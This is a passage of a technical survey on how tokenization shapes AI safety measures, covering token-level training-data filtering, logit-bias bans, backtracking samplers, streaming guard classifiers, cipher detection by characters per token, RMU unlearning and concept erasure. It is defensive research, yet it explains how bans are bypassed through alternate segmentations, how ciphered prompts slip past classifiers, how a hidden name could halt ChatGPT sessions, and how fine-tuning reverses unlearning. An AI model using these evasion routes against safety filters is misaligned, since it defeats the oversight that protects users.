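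*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the same idea to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of the network's parts, called experts. The method moves hazardous knowledge into separate experts that a developer can remove.

Rathi and Radford don't compare their filter with gradient routing directly. Token filtering gives finer control over which text the model learns from, whereas gradient routing tolerates missed labels better. Developers could in principle combine them by applying gradient routing to the tokens that a classifier labels with low confidence.

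### Positions in context, not vocabulary entries

Token filtering labels each occurrence of a token in the training data separately. The classifier can mark "virus" in an article about influenza and leave the same token alone in an article about computer security. It can also mark "the" in "insert the catheter", whereas a list of banned vocabulary entries would have to remove "the" everywhere. Such a list would also remove pieces of disease names from ordinary words that contain the same tokens.

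Cloud and colleagues used a method based on token identity, with some success. They routed 20 vocabulary entries related to virology, such as " virus", " genome" and " vaccine", to a fixed part of a model with 700 million parameters, whatever the surrounding text. They then deleted that part and retrained the model briefly, first on general text and then on two virology documents. The model's loss was 0.182 higher than before the deletion on virology text and 0.032 higher on general text. The virology increase was still 0.171 when the 20 entries were left out of the calculation, so the method had affected more than the model's predictions of those entries.

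Absorption probably explains this. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only " California" to one dimension of the hidden state, and related tokens such as " Oregon" and " Sacramento" also became associated with that dimension. A filter based on the same 20 tokens would not benefit from absorption, because the model would learn normally from every virology term that wasn't on the list. They note that their approach ignores neighbouring tokens and that some problems will probably need context.

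Rathi and Radford didn't test a filter based on a list of entries, so their results don't show how much context helps. A direct test would be to mark the same share of tokens using such a list and compare the loss on medicine and biology.

The tokenizer still affects a filter that uses context. If a developer marks a fixed share of all tokens, medical terms that split into many tokens use up that share faster, and the filter covers less medical text. Each transfer of the labels to a new tokenizer can also enlarge the marked text. To avoid this, developers could store the original labels as character ranges and convert them separately for each tokenizer.

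## Filtering prompts and outputs: token lists, strings and classifiers

Filtering the training data affects what a model learns. Once the model is in use, developers can also filter users' prompts and the model's outputs. Some of these filters ban tokens, some search for strings, and some use a second model to classify the text.

### Logit bias

Before a model chooses its next token, it gives every vocabulary entry $v$ a score $z_v$, called a logit. Logit bias adds a number $b_v$, chosen by the developer, before the model converts the scores to probabilities:

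$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v + b_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u + b_u}}$$

If only one entry has a bias $b$, the bias multiplies that entry's odds by $e^b$. A bias of −1 cuts the odds to about 37% of what they were, and a bias of 5 raises them about 148-fold. OpenAI accepts values from −100 to 100, and −100 in practice bans the entry.

The bias applies to a token ID, so a ban list only works with the tokenizer it was written for. An older OpenAI help page gave code meant to stop GPT-3.5 from continuing "Once upon a" with "time" by banning tokens 2435 and 640. A forum post, *Feedback on OpenAI API Documentation*, points out that those are the IDs for "time" and " time" in GPT-3's tokenizer. In GPT-3.5's tokenizer, the IDs are 1712 and 892, so the code would have banned two unrelated tokens. The code on the current page looks up the IDs for the chosen model.

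### Why it is hard to ban "cat"

As with "low" in the toy vocabulary, banning a word's own entries doesn't stop the model from writing the word. If a developer bans "cat", " cat", "Cat", " Cat" and " cats", the model can still write " c" and then "at".

How often this happens depends on what else the model could write. In the invented example below, one prompt asks for a story about a pet and the other asks the model to repeat the word "cat".

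| Next token | Story | Story, " cat" banned | Repetition | Repetition, " cat" banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " cat" | 0.600 | 0 | 0.998 | 0 |
| " c" | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| All others | 0.399 | 0.9975 | 0.001 | 0.5 |

In the story, the model will almost always choose another animal. In the repetition task, it starts spelling the banned word half the time. It may not finish, because models give a low probability to tokens that continue a word from an unusual split, so the ban could produce a garbled word instead.

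A ban can also block words it was not meant to block, as the ban on "low" did with "lowest". *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which is split into "cat" and "atonic", so banning its first token also blocks "cat".

vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, has a more precise ban. For a word with several tokens, its code blocks only the last one, and only when the tokens before it match the rest of the word. It would block "atonic" after "cat" but leave "cat" alone. However, the code compares token numbers, not text, so "cat", "aton", "ic" would get through.

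The code can also fail to ban words in the middle of a sentence. It encodes each banned word with and without a leading space, but it keeps the version with the space only if both versions have the same number of tokens. If "tapestry" took two tokens and " tapestry" took one, the code would ban only the version without the space, and the model could still write the word in most sentences.

### Following a string across token boundaries

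A decoder (the program that picks each token from the model's probabilities) can avoid these gaps by checking the text itself. It keeps track of how many letters of the forbidden string the output currently ends with. Before each step, it reads every candidate token letter by letter and blocks any token that would complete the string. For the forbidden string "cat":

| Output so far | Letters matched | Candidate token | Result |
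|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | " cat" | blocked |
| the | 0 | " c" | allowed, 1 letter matched |
| the c | 1 | "up" | allowed, 0 letters matched |
| the c | 1 | "at" | blocked |
| the ca | 2 | "ts" | blocked |

Matching against the decoded text catches a string however the model splits it, but a filter for "cat" also blocks "education" and "delicate". The developer could require a space or punctuation mark on both sides, but when the model writes " cat", the word might end there or become "category". Blocking " cat" at that point may also block "category". If the decoder allows " cat", it then has to block every space and punctuation mark that could follow, which forces the model to extend it into a longer word.

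Blocking phrases has a similar problem. If the decoder blocks only the token that would complete "voice barely above a whisper", the model has already written most of the cliché and has to end it some other way.

### Backtracking

Paech and colleagues instead let the model finish a forbidden phrase and then go back. Their sampler has three steps:

1. After each new token, search the output for any forbidden phrase.
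2. If one appears, delete everything from its first token onwards.
3. Lower the probability of that first token at that position, and choose again.

The new probability depends on a strength $s$ between 0 and 1:

$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \cdot 10^{-10s}$$

With a low strength, the model can still use a phrase when nothing else fits. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next-best token, "Mural", 0.0005. With $s = 0.2$, "Tapestry" falls to 0.0099. The sampler discards tokens with less than a tenth of the top token's probability, which rules out "Mural", so the model still picks "Tapestry". With $s = 0.4$, "Tapestry" would fall to 0.000099 and "Mural" would be more likely.

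The reduction applies only at the position where the phrase began, so "cat" stays available everywhere else. A token ban applies at every position.

The researchers compared the two methods on Gemma 3 12B with lists of 2,000 to 8,000 phrases that models overuse. The model responded to 1,000 creative writing prompts, and GPT-5 graded the responses. Without any ban, the writing scored 67.8 out of 100. Backtracking removed every listed phrase and slightly improved the score. With token banning, the score fell to 28 for the longest list, and the text became repetitive and incoherent.

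Token banning did so badly partly because the researchers used its crudest form, which bans the first token of each phrase everywhere. With 8,000 phrases, this blocks tokens that begin many ordinary words. The researchers didn't test banning token sequences, as vLLM does, which should do much less damage.

Backtracking also slows generation. It reduced tokens per second by 69% with 1,000 forbidden phrases and by 96% with 8,000, though the researchers call these worst-case figures and a better implementation could reduce the slowdown. To avoid backtracking, they also trained the model to prefer other tokens at the positions where forbidden phrases had begun. With the longest list, this training removed 83% of the phrases and left the writing score almost unchanged, at 67.5.

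These experiments are about style, and Paech and colleagues leave toxic text to future work. Any other wording will do when the sampler removes a cliché, but when it removes the name of a dangerous chemical, the model may still describe the chemical in other words. Earlier machine translation work cited by Paech and colleagues found that models can also get around banned words with small spelling changes or related word forms.

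### ChatGPT and "David Mayer"

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT ended the conversation with an error message, such as "I'm unable to produce a response", whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". At least five other names had the same effect. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes this to a hard-coded filter on the output. The names did not cause this problem for developers who used OpenAI's models through its API, so the block was part of the ChatGPT product rather than learned by the model.

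The first name on the list was probably that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that he went to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower in the case. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and removed the name from the list in early December.

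The filter prevented false claims about a person by blocking all claims about anyone with that name. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help with a class list that includes a student named David Mayer. The filter also gave outsiders a way to interrupt ChatGPT. A prompt engineer showed that an image containing the name in faint print could end a session, and a website could probably have kept ChatGPT from discussing its pages by including one of the names.

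None of these side effects come from the tokenizer. A perfect string match would have them too, because the string "David Mayer" doesn't identify a particular person. A filter has to use context to tell a false accusation from a class list.

### Judging a whole text or each token

Classifiers can use context. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes two kinds that can be compared closely because Alibaba's Qwen team built both from the same models. Qwen3Guard-Gen reads a complete prompt or response and generates a label of safe, controversial or unsafe. Qwen3Guard-Stream labels each token of a response as it arrives. It resembles a probe on hidden states, but it uses the guard model's hidden states rather than those of the model generating the response.

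The streaming version needs training examples that show where a response becomes unsafe. To find that point, the team cut each unsafe response after every token $i$ and had several language models continue the beginning $P_i$ in $k$ different ways. The first unsafe token is the earliest one that passes two tests:

$$i^* = \min\Big\{\, i \;:\; \tfrac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} u(P_i, R_{ij}) \geq 0.85 \;\text{ and }\; P_i \text{ is already unsafe} \Big\}$$

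Here $R_{ij}$ is a continuation, and $u$ is 1 if Qwen3Guard-Gen classifies the combined text as unsafe or controversial. A large language model checks the second condition, because a harmless beginning can also have mostly harmful continuations. All tokens from $i^*$ onwards get the unsafe label.

The table shows F1 scores for the versions with 8 billion parameters.

| Test | Whole text | Streaming |
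|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 90.0 | 88.3 |
| English responses | 83.9 | 81.1 |
| Chinese prompts | 85.1 | 84.4 |
| Chinese responses | 87.1 | 85.0 |
| Multilingual prompts | 85.0 | 82.7 |
| Multilingual responses | 77.6 | 75.8 |

Streaming lowers scores by about two points on average. Both versions read a prompt in full before judging it, so the gap on prompts can't be due to the streaming version seeing only part of the text, which is the team's explanation. The gap was much larger for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), which scored 74.8 on multilingual prompts with the whole-text version and 64.4 with streaming. All the scores are somewhat inflated, because for each benchmark the team counted controversial texts as safe or unsafe, whichever gave the better result.

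### How quickly a streaming classifier reacts

People marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 responses. In 86.0% of them, the first token that the classifier Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged was in that sentence. Responses that included the model's written reasoning were harder for the classifier, which caught the problem within 128 tokens in 66.8% of them. A delay of 128 tokens is roughly 100 English words, which a user may already have read.

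A whole-text classifier can also monitor a response in progress, but it has to reread the text from the beginning at each check. If it checks after every 32 tokens, it processes 32 + 64 + … + 1,024 = 16,896 tokens for a 1,024-token response, about 16 times as many as the streaming version. Storing its earlier computations would avoid much of this repeated work.

Streaming classifiers need a rule for when to stop the response. *NExT-Guard* (2026) compares several streaming classifiers and counts a response as unsafe if the classifier triggers at any point. Under this rule, longer responses have more chances of a false alarm, as with probes that use the maximum score. Qwen3Guard-Stream reduces the risk by requiring two flagged tokens in a row.

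The effect of a rule that stops a response when consecutive tokens are flagged depends on the tokenizer. If the classifier wrongly flags a harmless word that is a single token, the response continues. If it wrongly flags every piece of a harmless drug name that takes four tokens, the name alone can stop the response. In languages with high fertility (many tokens per word), most words have enough tokens to do this. Requiring flags on two consecutive words would treat languages more equally. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* doesn't test this.

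### A classifier with a different tokenizer

Qwen3Guard-Stream takes token IDs as input. Qwen therefore recommends it for models that share Qwen3's tokenizer. For other models, developers have to convert the output to text and tokenize it again as it arrives.

That is awkward when a piece of output ends in the middle of a word. Suppose the classifier uses the toy tokenizer from earlier, and the other model outputs "lowest" as "lowes" and "t". After the first piece, the classifier's tokenizer produces "low" and "es". When the "t" arrives, the canonical segmentation becomes "low" and "est", but the classifier has already processed "es". The developer can append "t", which gives the classifier a segmentation that was rare in its training data, or hold back each word until it is complete, which adds a delay. Chinese and Thai don't mark the ends of words with spaces, so the developer would need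 another rule for them. When a token contains only part of a character, the developer has to wait for the rest of the character with either approach.

A whole-text classifier avoids this problem because it tokenizes the finished text once. Its tokens may still differ from those the model generated, but each system processes the text in its own canonical segmentation.

### Text that comes back as different tokens

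A mismatch can occur even when both systems use the same tokenizer, because models sometimes generate non-canonical segmentations. Yan and Murawaki (2025), in *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that generates " no" and then "body", although the tokenizer encodes " nobody" as one token.

Three models generated 1,000 token sequences of each length, which were converted to text and tokenized again. The table shows how many sequences had at least one different token afterward.

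| Tokens written | Llama 2 7B (English) | Swallow 7B (Japanese) | Qwen2.5 7B (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 17.7% | 9.6% | 18.1% |
| 400 | 53.0% | 34.2% | 66.4% |

Individual mismatches are rare. The Llama figures fit a constant risk of about 0.19% per token, since $1 - 0.9981^{100} \approx 17\%$ and $1 - 0.9981^{400} \approx 53\%$. Some of Llama's mismatches came from special markers for the start and end of a text, so the rate for ordinary English words is lower.

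Many mismatches disappear as the text continues. In Qwen2.5 and Swallow, which often split a character across several tokens, 88% and 82% of mismatches disappeared, compared with only 9% in Llama 2. Yan and Murawaki's method therefore waits for a few tokens before correcting a mismatch. If the mismatch is still there, the method returns to the position where it began and chooses a different token.

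They developed this for watermarks, which mark a text as AI-generated through a statistical pattern in its tokens. One changed token in 500 probably makes little difference for a classifier, but it matters more for filters that look for exact token sequences, because a search of the re-encoded text can find a sequence the model never generated or miss one it did. A developer who stores conversations only as text and later runs a probe on them will also get hidden states slightly different from the original ones. Storing the token numbers as well avoids this.

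### Counting characters per token

One defence uses the tokenizer to detect unusual text. Some users disguise harmful requests with a cipher or an encoding that the model can decode but a classifier can't. Such text is rare in the tokenizer's training corpus, so it breaks into many short tokens. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) flags a prompt if its average number of characters per token is too low.

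For example, GPT-4o's tokenizer uses 128 tokens for an English passage of 613 characters, or 4.8 characters per token. When a cipher shifts each letter three places in the alphabet, the same passage takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The threshold for this tokenizer is 2.92 characters per token, and the thresholds for Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 are between 2.69 and 2.81.

The researchers tested the filter on about 20,000 English prompts and five disguised versions of each. It classified 99.1–99.9% of prompts correctly, depending on the tokenizer and the disguise. With Qwen3's tokenizer, accuracy was 99.6% for four of the five disguises, which suggests that nearly all the errors were ordinary prompts wrongly flagged as disguised. Each test had equal numbers of ordinary and disguised prompts, so the filter would wrongly flag about 0.8% of ordinary ones. That is eight times the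 refusal rate Anthropic allowed for its weapons probe on ordinary conversations. But the filter takes very little compute to run, so a developer could use it to choose which prompts to check more closely.

False alarms are probably more common outside ordinary English prose. The filter could hardly distinguish normal Chinese and Arabic from disguised English. Zychlinski and Kainan address this with GPT-2's tokenizer, which breaks most characters in these scripts into bytes. They decode each token separately, add up the lengths of the results and divide by the length of the text. The ratio is 1 for plain English and higher for Chinese or Arabic, so the filter can use it to identify and exempt text in these scripts. This exemption prevents the filter from detecting disguised Chinese or Arabic, which the researchers didn't test.

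This correction may not help languages that use the Latin alphabet but take many tokens, such as Tahitian. Serval's ratio for GPT-5's tokenizer is 2.08, so if English averages 4.8 characters per token, a Tahitian translation with the same number of characters averages 2.3. That is below the threshold for GPT-4o, and the translation would have to be at least 27% longer than the English text to pass.

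The researchers didn't test computer code either. Code often contains long numbers, random-looking identifiers and encoded data, which all break into short tokens. A tokenizer that gives each digit its own token, as Qwen3.8's does, averages one character per token on a long number.

To find a disguised passage inside a normal prompt, the researchers apply the same threshold to a sliding window of five tokens. They give an example but don't report how often this method raises false alarms. Rare names could cause many of them. For example, the invented surname "Velmorand" has nine letters in five tokens, an average of 1.8 letters per token, so the method would flag it at any of the four thresholds.

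## Interventions that do not depend on the segmentation

A decoder that matches text instead of token IDs avoids the gaps in a list of banned tokens, but it doesn't change what the model knows or how it represents a word. To make other techniques less dependent on the tokenizer, developers can train the model on many segmentations, compute over whole strings, change the units the model reads, or alter its hidden states directly.

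### Training on varied segmentations

Models handle unusual segmentations worse partly because these are rare in training. BPE-dropout (2020) adds some by randomly skipping merges while encoding the training text. For example, the toy tokenizer normally splits "lowest" into "low" and "est". If it skips the merge that creates "es", it can't build "est" either, so the model receives "low", "e", "s" and "t".

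*StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025) modifies text after it has been tokenized. It picks a token at random and, where possible, replaces it with two vocabulary entries that spell the same text, so "low" might become "lo" and "w". By default it does this once for every ten tokens. It needs only the vocabulary, so developers can use it with any tokenizer and switch it on or off at any stage of training. BPE-dropout, by contrast, needs the full list of merges and can produce pieces that are not in the model's vocabulary.

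Pretraining with StochasTok didn't lower the scores of 50-million-parameter models on standard language benchmarks. The StochasTok paper also compared the hidden states of differently split versions of the same word. These states moved closer together from layer to layer in the StochasTok model, but not in the ordinary one. A probe or an edit should therefore carry over better from one segmentation to another, though the paper didn't test this. The benefit may be smaller in larger models such as Llama 2 7B, which rebuild many split words without special training.

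In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on accuracy. They fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion parameters on questions about the letters in words, then tested it on similar questions with random segmentations. They also built a sampler, Uniform-K, because StochasTok favours some segmentations and can't reach others. For example, StochasTok can split "revolution" into "re", "vol" and "ution" only if "revol" or "volution" is also in the vocabulary. Uniform-K gives the same probability to every segmentation at a chosen distance from the canonical one.

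| Segmentation in fine-tuning | Accuracy, canonical | Change with random segmentation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 94.0% | −29.8 |
| StochasTok, 1 split per 10 tokens | 94.8% | −11.7 |
| StochasTok, 1 split per 2 tokens | 94.8% | −0.5 |
| Uniform-K, 1 split per 10 tokens | 93.8% | −4.8 |
| Uniform-K, 1 split per 2 tokens | 96.2% | −0.6 |

With enough splits, the loss almost disappears, and accuracy on canonical text doesn't fall. But these results are averages over random segmentations. When the researchers searched for the segmentation of each question most likely to cause a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 6.1% after canonical fine-tuning and to 69.6% after fine-tuning with Uniform-K. Training on varied segmentations therefore makes such failures rarer but doesn't rule them out.

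Varying the segmentation in pretraining gave a small model only mild protection if fine-tuning then used the canonical segmentation. Safety training usually comes late, so developers would probably have to vary the segmentation there too. An alternative that requires no training is to put ten solved examples with varied segmentations in the prompt. With these examples, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost 5.9 points on the letter questions instead of 13.6.

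Varied segmentation makes training sequences longer but adds no computation when the model is in use. The evidence for it is narrow. Steger and colleagues tested only question answering, and the large gains came on the kind of question the model had trained on. Ghosh and Jyothi found only slight improvements in a study of 27 languages. Unlearning would be a natural thing to test next, because Baser and colleagues found that many alternative segmentations of a prompt bring back an answer that developers had edited or unlearned. A developer could sample a new segmentation of the forget set at every training step.

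### The probability of a string

A token model can write the same string in several ways, so the probability of the string is a sum over all its segmentations:

$$P(s) = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}(s)} \; \prod_{i} p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$$

Here $\mathcal{T}(s)$ is the set of token sequences that spell $s$. Most unlearning losses and tests use only the canonical sequence, so they can miss the others. For example, a vocabulary might spell the invented drug name "Zelpran" either as a single token or as "Zel" plus "pran". Gradient ascent on the single token lowers its probability from 0.6 to 0.0001. The probabilities of the other tokens rise in proportion to their previous values, so "Zel" goes from 0.002 to 0.005. The probability of "pran" after "Zel" stays at 0.5.

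| Segmentation | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| "Zelpran" | 0.6 | 0.0001 |
| "Zel" + "pran" | 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.001 | 0.005 × 0.5 = 0.0025 |
| Whole string | 0.601 | 0.0026 |

A test of only the canonical token would show that the name had become 6,000 times less likely. But the full string has become only about 230 times less likely, and 96% of its remaining probability comes from the segmentation that the loss did not include.

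An unlearning loss could also use the sum directly. Its gradient is an average over the segmentations, weighted by how much each one contributes:

$$\nabla \log P(s) = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}(s)} \frac{P(t)}{P(s)}\, \nabla \log P(t)$$

In the example, the single token gets 99.8% of the weight at first. Once its probability has fallen to 0.0001, "Zel" plus "pran" gets 96% of the weight, so the loss shifts to whichever segmentation the model could still use. This follows from the formula but has not been tested as an unlearning method.

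Real strings have too many segmentations to add up their probabilities one by one. In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024) count 78 for "Hello, world" in GPT-2, with nearly all the probability on the canonical one. A string that more text will follow has many more, because the last token can extend past the end of the string. "Hello, worl" has 36,608 token sequences, one of which is "Hello", "," and " world".

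The researchers therefore follow only the $K$ most promising partial sequences as they move through the text. With this method, Llama 3.1 8B needed 0.53 bits to encode each byte of Wikipedia text, compared with 0.66 using the canonical segmentation alone, so the other segmentations together contributed noticeably to the probability. Raising $K$ from 2 to 128 barely changed the result but slowed the calculation from 36 bytes per second to 3. The researchers expect models trained on random segmentations to need a larger $K$, because their probability is less concentrated, which would make string probabilities slower to calculate.

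### Byte probabilities from a token model

The same idea can turn a token model into one that predicts the next byte. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) shows that every token model has a byte-level version that gives the same probabilities to the same texts, without any retraining.

Suppose a prompt ends in "lowes", which the toy tokenizer splits into "low" and "es". The model then almost never writes "t", because "est" was a single token in training. A byte-level method instead goes back to "low" and considers every canonical continuation that begins with "es". If the model gives "est" a probability of 0.3 and "es" 0.01, the method gives "t" a probability of 0.3 / 0.31 ≈ 97% as the next letter.

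*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this efficiently for BPE. A BPE sequence is canonical exactly when each pair of neighbouring tokens is, so checking pairs rules out most sequences early. The remaining ones differ only near the end of the prompt. On English text cut off at a random point, the method raised a small OLMo 2 model's accuracy at predicting the next character from 29.5% to 81.6%. For a small Qwen3 model on Chinese text, it raised accuracy from 32.8% to 52.7%.

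Correcting the end of a prompt this way took only 0.72 extra tokens of computation on average, for prompts of about 24 tokens. The model can then continue with normal tokens. Generating the whole text byte by byte is slower because the model must predict each byte.

The method leaves out non-canonical sequences, which is an important gap for safety tests. In the "Zelpran" example, it would count the single token but not "Zel" plus "pran", whereas Vieira and colleagues' sum includes both. A developer who wants to know whether a model can still write a name should use the full sum.

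Another option is to stop the model from writing non-canonical sequences. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) describes methods that set the probability of these sequences to zero. Combined with a ban on the canonical tokens of "Zelpran", this would prevent the model from writing that exact string, but not other spellings. This approach doesn't change how the model reads a prompt.

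Byte probabilities also let developers compare and combine models with different tokenizers. Comparing models per byte avoids the distortion of averaging per token. To combine models, Hayase and colleagues took the difference between a small OLMo 2 model's predictions before and after instruction tuning, and added it to the predictions of an untuned Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's score on a test of following instructions rose from 0.9% to 33.5%. The same approach might transfer refusals, but the researchers didn't try that.

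### Models that read bytes

Byte-level models remove the fixed vocabulary. Each text has only one byte sequence, so nobody can give the model the same string in a different segmentation. But byte sequences are several times longer than token sequences, and most recent designs group the bytes again inside the model.

In the Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), a small language model first estimates how uncertain the next byte is. According to *KazByte* (2026), which adapts Qwen models to Kazakh, BLT starts a new group, called a patch, wherever this entropy exceeds a threshold $\theta$:

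$$H(x_i) = -\sum_{v=0}^{255} p(x_i = v \mid x_{<i}) \log p(x_i = v \mid x_{<i}) > \theta$$

A predictable word ending stays in the current patch, while an unexpected word starts a new one. Patches average about four bytes. A light encoder turns each patch into a vector, a large transformer processes these vectors, and a light decoder turns the results back into bytes. H-Net has a similar structure but learns where to put the boundaries during training. The model in *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (2026) also learns its boundaries, using a predictor that gives each byte a probability of ending a segment.

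According to *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026), BLT's developers found that it could match token models in a study with up to 8 billion parameters and 4 trillion bytes of text. The remaining problem is speed, because BLT generates one byte at a time and has to load the decoder's weights repeatedly to write what a token model writes in one step. In *Fast Byte Latent Transformer*, Kallini, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) let the decoder draft several bytes before the full model checks them. They estimate this reduces memory traffic by up to 77% with no loss of quality. A version that fills in whole blocks of bytes at once reduces it by up to 92% but does somewhat worse on tasks.

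Developers can also convert an existing model to work on bytes. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) did this to Olmo 3 7B with less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget. The converted model comes close to the original on most tasks and does much better on questions about characters. However, *Bolmo* noted in December 2025 that all leading models still used tokens made of words or parts of words.

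Bolmo also retains much of the old tokenizer. The researchers trained its boundary predictor to copy the old tokenizer's boundaries, which it does with over 99% accuracy, and each patch is represented by its last byte. Someone probing Bolmo's main layers would therefore have nearly the same choice of positions as before. The model also adds to each byte the old embedding of the longest vocabulary entry that ends there, so an under-trained embedding could still reach the model.

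BLT sets patch boundaries according to how predictable the text is, so a rare drug name may take several patches when it first appears and fewer when it is repeated. A probe that averages over patches would then give the two mentions different weights. Bytes also treat languages unequally, since UTF-8 uses one byte for most English characters and usually three for a Chinese one. In TokSuite, the model with a byte tokenizer was about as sensitive to altered text as the average model.

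Minixhofer and colleagues evaluated Bolmo on code, maths, question answering and character tasks, and Kallini and colleagues evaluated their models mainly on translation and code. Neither group tested unlearning, probes or content filters, but some consequences are clear from the byte-level design. A ban list of single bytes can't work because the 256 bytes occur in every kind of text, so an output filter has to match strings. A forgetting loss would have to pick out the bytes that carry a fact, and a name's later bytes are usually even easier to predict than its later tokens.

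### Tokens that span several words

Tokenizers such as SuperBPE instead make the unit larger, by allowing tokens to cross spaces. A common name like "New York" can then be a single token, with one embedding for the whole name. Rare names, which matter more for safety, will seldom get their own token.

Longer tokens also make it harder to isolate a name. If a vocabulary had separate entries for " New York" and " New York Times", banning one would not ban the other. If it also had an entry for " York is", a method that edits the last token of a name would sometimes find no token that ends where the name does. Hayase and colleagues point out that a prompt can also end inside a token even when it ends with a complete word, as already happens in Chinese. As with byte-level models, good results on ordinary benchmarks don't show whether probes or unlearning still work.

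### RMU and its token positions

RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) came out together with WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge. It doesn't lower the probability of any token. Instead, it trains the model so that its hidden states in one layer become useless on the forget set and stay the same on the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n_f}\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{forget}} \lVert h_t - c\,u \rVert^2 \;+\; \frac{\alpha}{n_r}\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{retain}} \lVert h_t - h_t^{\text{orig}} \rVert^2$$

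Here $u$ is a random direction, $c$ sets how far the states should move, $h_t^{\text{orig}}$ is the original model's hidden state, and $\alpha$ balances the two parts. After training, the later layers receive much the same meaningless vector whenever the text is about the unwanted subject. The loss doesn't refer to vocabulary entries, so it can depend on the subject of a text rather than its exact words. RMU clearly outscored negative preference optimization in Yüce and colleagues' tests.

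But both sums run over token positions, so the tokenizer still affects the result. A five-token drug name contributes five times as many terms to the loss as a one-token name. Ordinary words in the forget set count as much as technical terms, and only the retain set protects them. At the "V" of "Velmorand", the model hasn't read the rest of the name, so moving that hidden state may also disturb other words that start with "V" in a similar context. If the chosen layer is early, the model may not have finished combining the pieces even at the end of a long name. Developers normally run RMU on canonical text, so the hidden states may not move for other segmentations.

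RMU is also easy to undo. In Rathi and Radford's tests, a few steps of fine-tuning reversed most of its effect, probably because RMU disrupts access to the knowledge but leaves much of it in the weights, so fine-tuning only has to restore access.

### Linear concept erasure

Linear concept erasure removes the information that a linear probe would use. In its simplest form, it takes the average hidden state $\mu_1$ at positions with the concept and $\mu_0$ at positions without it, and removes the direction between them from every hidden state:

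$$v = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_0 \rVert}, \qquad h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

The two averages are then equal, which guarantees that no linear probe trained on those positions can achieve a lower loss than one that ignores the hidden state. LEACE, the best-known method, provides the same guarantee with the smallest possible average change to the hidden states.

The guarantee depends on which positions go into the averages. Suppose hidden states have only two numbers, one for the concept "dangerous drug" and one for "start of an unusual word", and both are 0 in other text. If every drug name were a single token with the state (4, 0), erasure would remove the concept completely. Now suppose every name takes three tokens, and only the last one carries the concept:

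| Position | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| First piece | (0, 2) | (−1, 1) |
| Middle piece | (0, 2) | (−1, 1) |
| Last piece | (4, 0) | (2, −2) |
| Average | (1.33, 1.33) | (0, 0) |

The average now matches that of other text, so the guarantee holds for a probe trained on all three positions. But a probe trained only on last pieces can still distinguish (2, −2) from (0, 0), because the early pieces turned the estimated direction away from the concept and left half of the concept's original strength in place. Developers can avoid this by computing the averages from last pieces only, but then they need to know where each name ends.

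Later layers are nonlinear, so they may use traces of a concept that a linear probe can't. If developers apply concept erasure while the model runs, anyone with the weights can leave it out.

### Whether safety work should leave the token level

The main argument for interventions that don't depend on tokens is that the things developers care about rarely correspond to single tokens. The name of a drug or person, or the description of a plan to cause harm, usually spans several tokens, which may mean nothing alone. The segmentation also changes with the spelling, the language and the model. A technique that depends on it can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge, and developers have to rebuild it for every new tokenizer, even though the strings and meanings they are targeting stay the same.

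Token positions are the smallest units at which developers can read or train a standard model, and this resolution is useful. Token-level filtering removed medical knowledge far more thoroughly than document filtering did. A sparse autoencoder or a small classifier can score every position automatically, so labels are easy to produce. A monitor that checks each token can also stop a harmful answer while the model is still writing it.

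Distinguishing techniques that depend on token identity from those that use token positions resolves much of the disagreement. Ban lists fail because they are tied to particular vocabulary entries. The benefits of fine resolution, easy labeling and fast action require only token positions and context to interpret them. Methods that use positions also have problems, as the RMU and concept erasure examples show. Developers can reduce these problems by pooling scores over words or characters and by testing several segmentations.

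Replacing the tokenizer may not solve the problem either. In *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (January 2026), Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues argue that byte-level methods "relocate" tokenizer design rather than remove it, because the model must then find word structure by itself. They add that models without discrete boundaries are harder to analyse. Bolmo and BLT fit the first claim, since both still group bytes into patches. The second is less certain, because patches are also discrete positions that a probe could read.

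Alqahtani and colleagues want developers to treat the tokenizer as a central design decision. They present no new experiments and describe their claims as hypotheses. Under their proposal, developers would choose the tokenizer together with the model's architecture and intended languages, test it, revise it in light of the model's behaviour, and publish their reasons. Many of the recommended checks need no retraining. For example, developers can compare the number of tokens per character across languages, look for words that break into too many pieces, and search for under-trained vocabulary entries. A safety team could extend this audit to the names it plans to filter, probe or unlearn, and record how many tokens each one takes, with and without a leading space and in each language the model supports.
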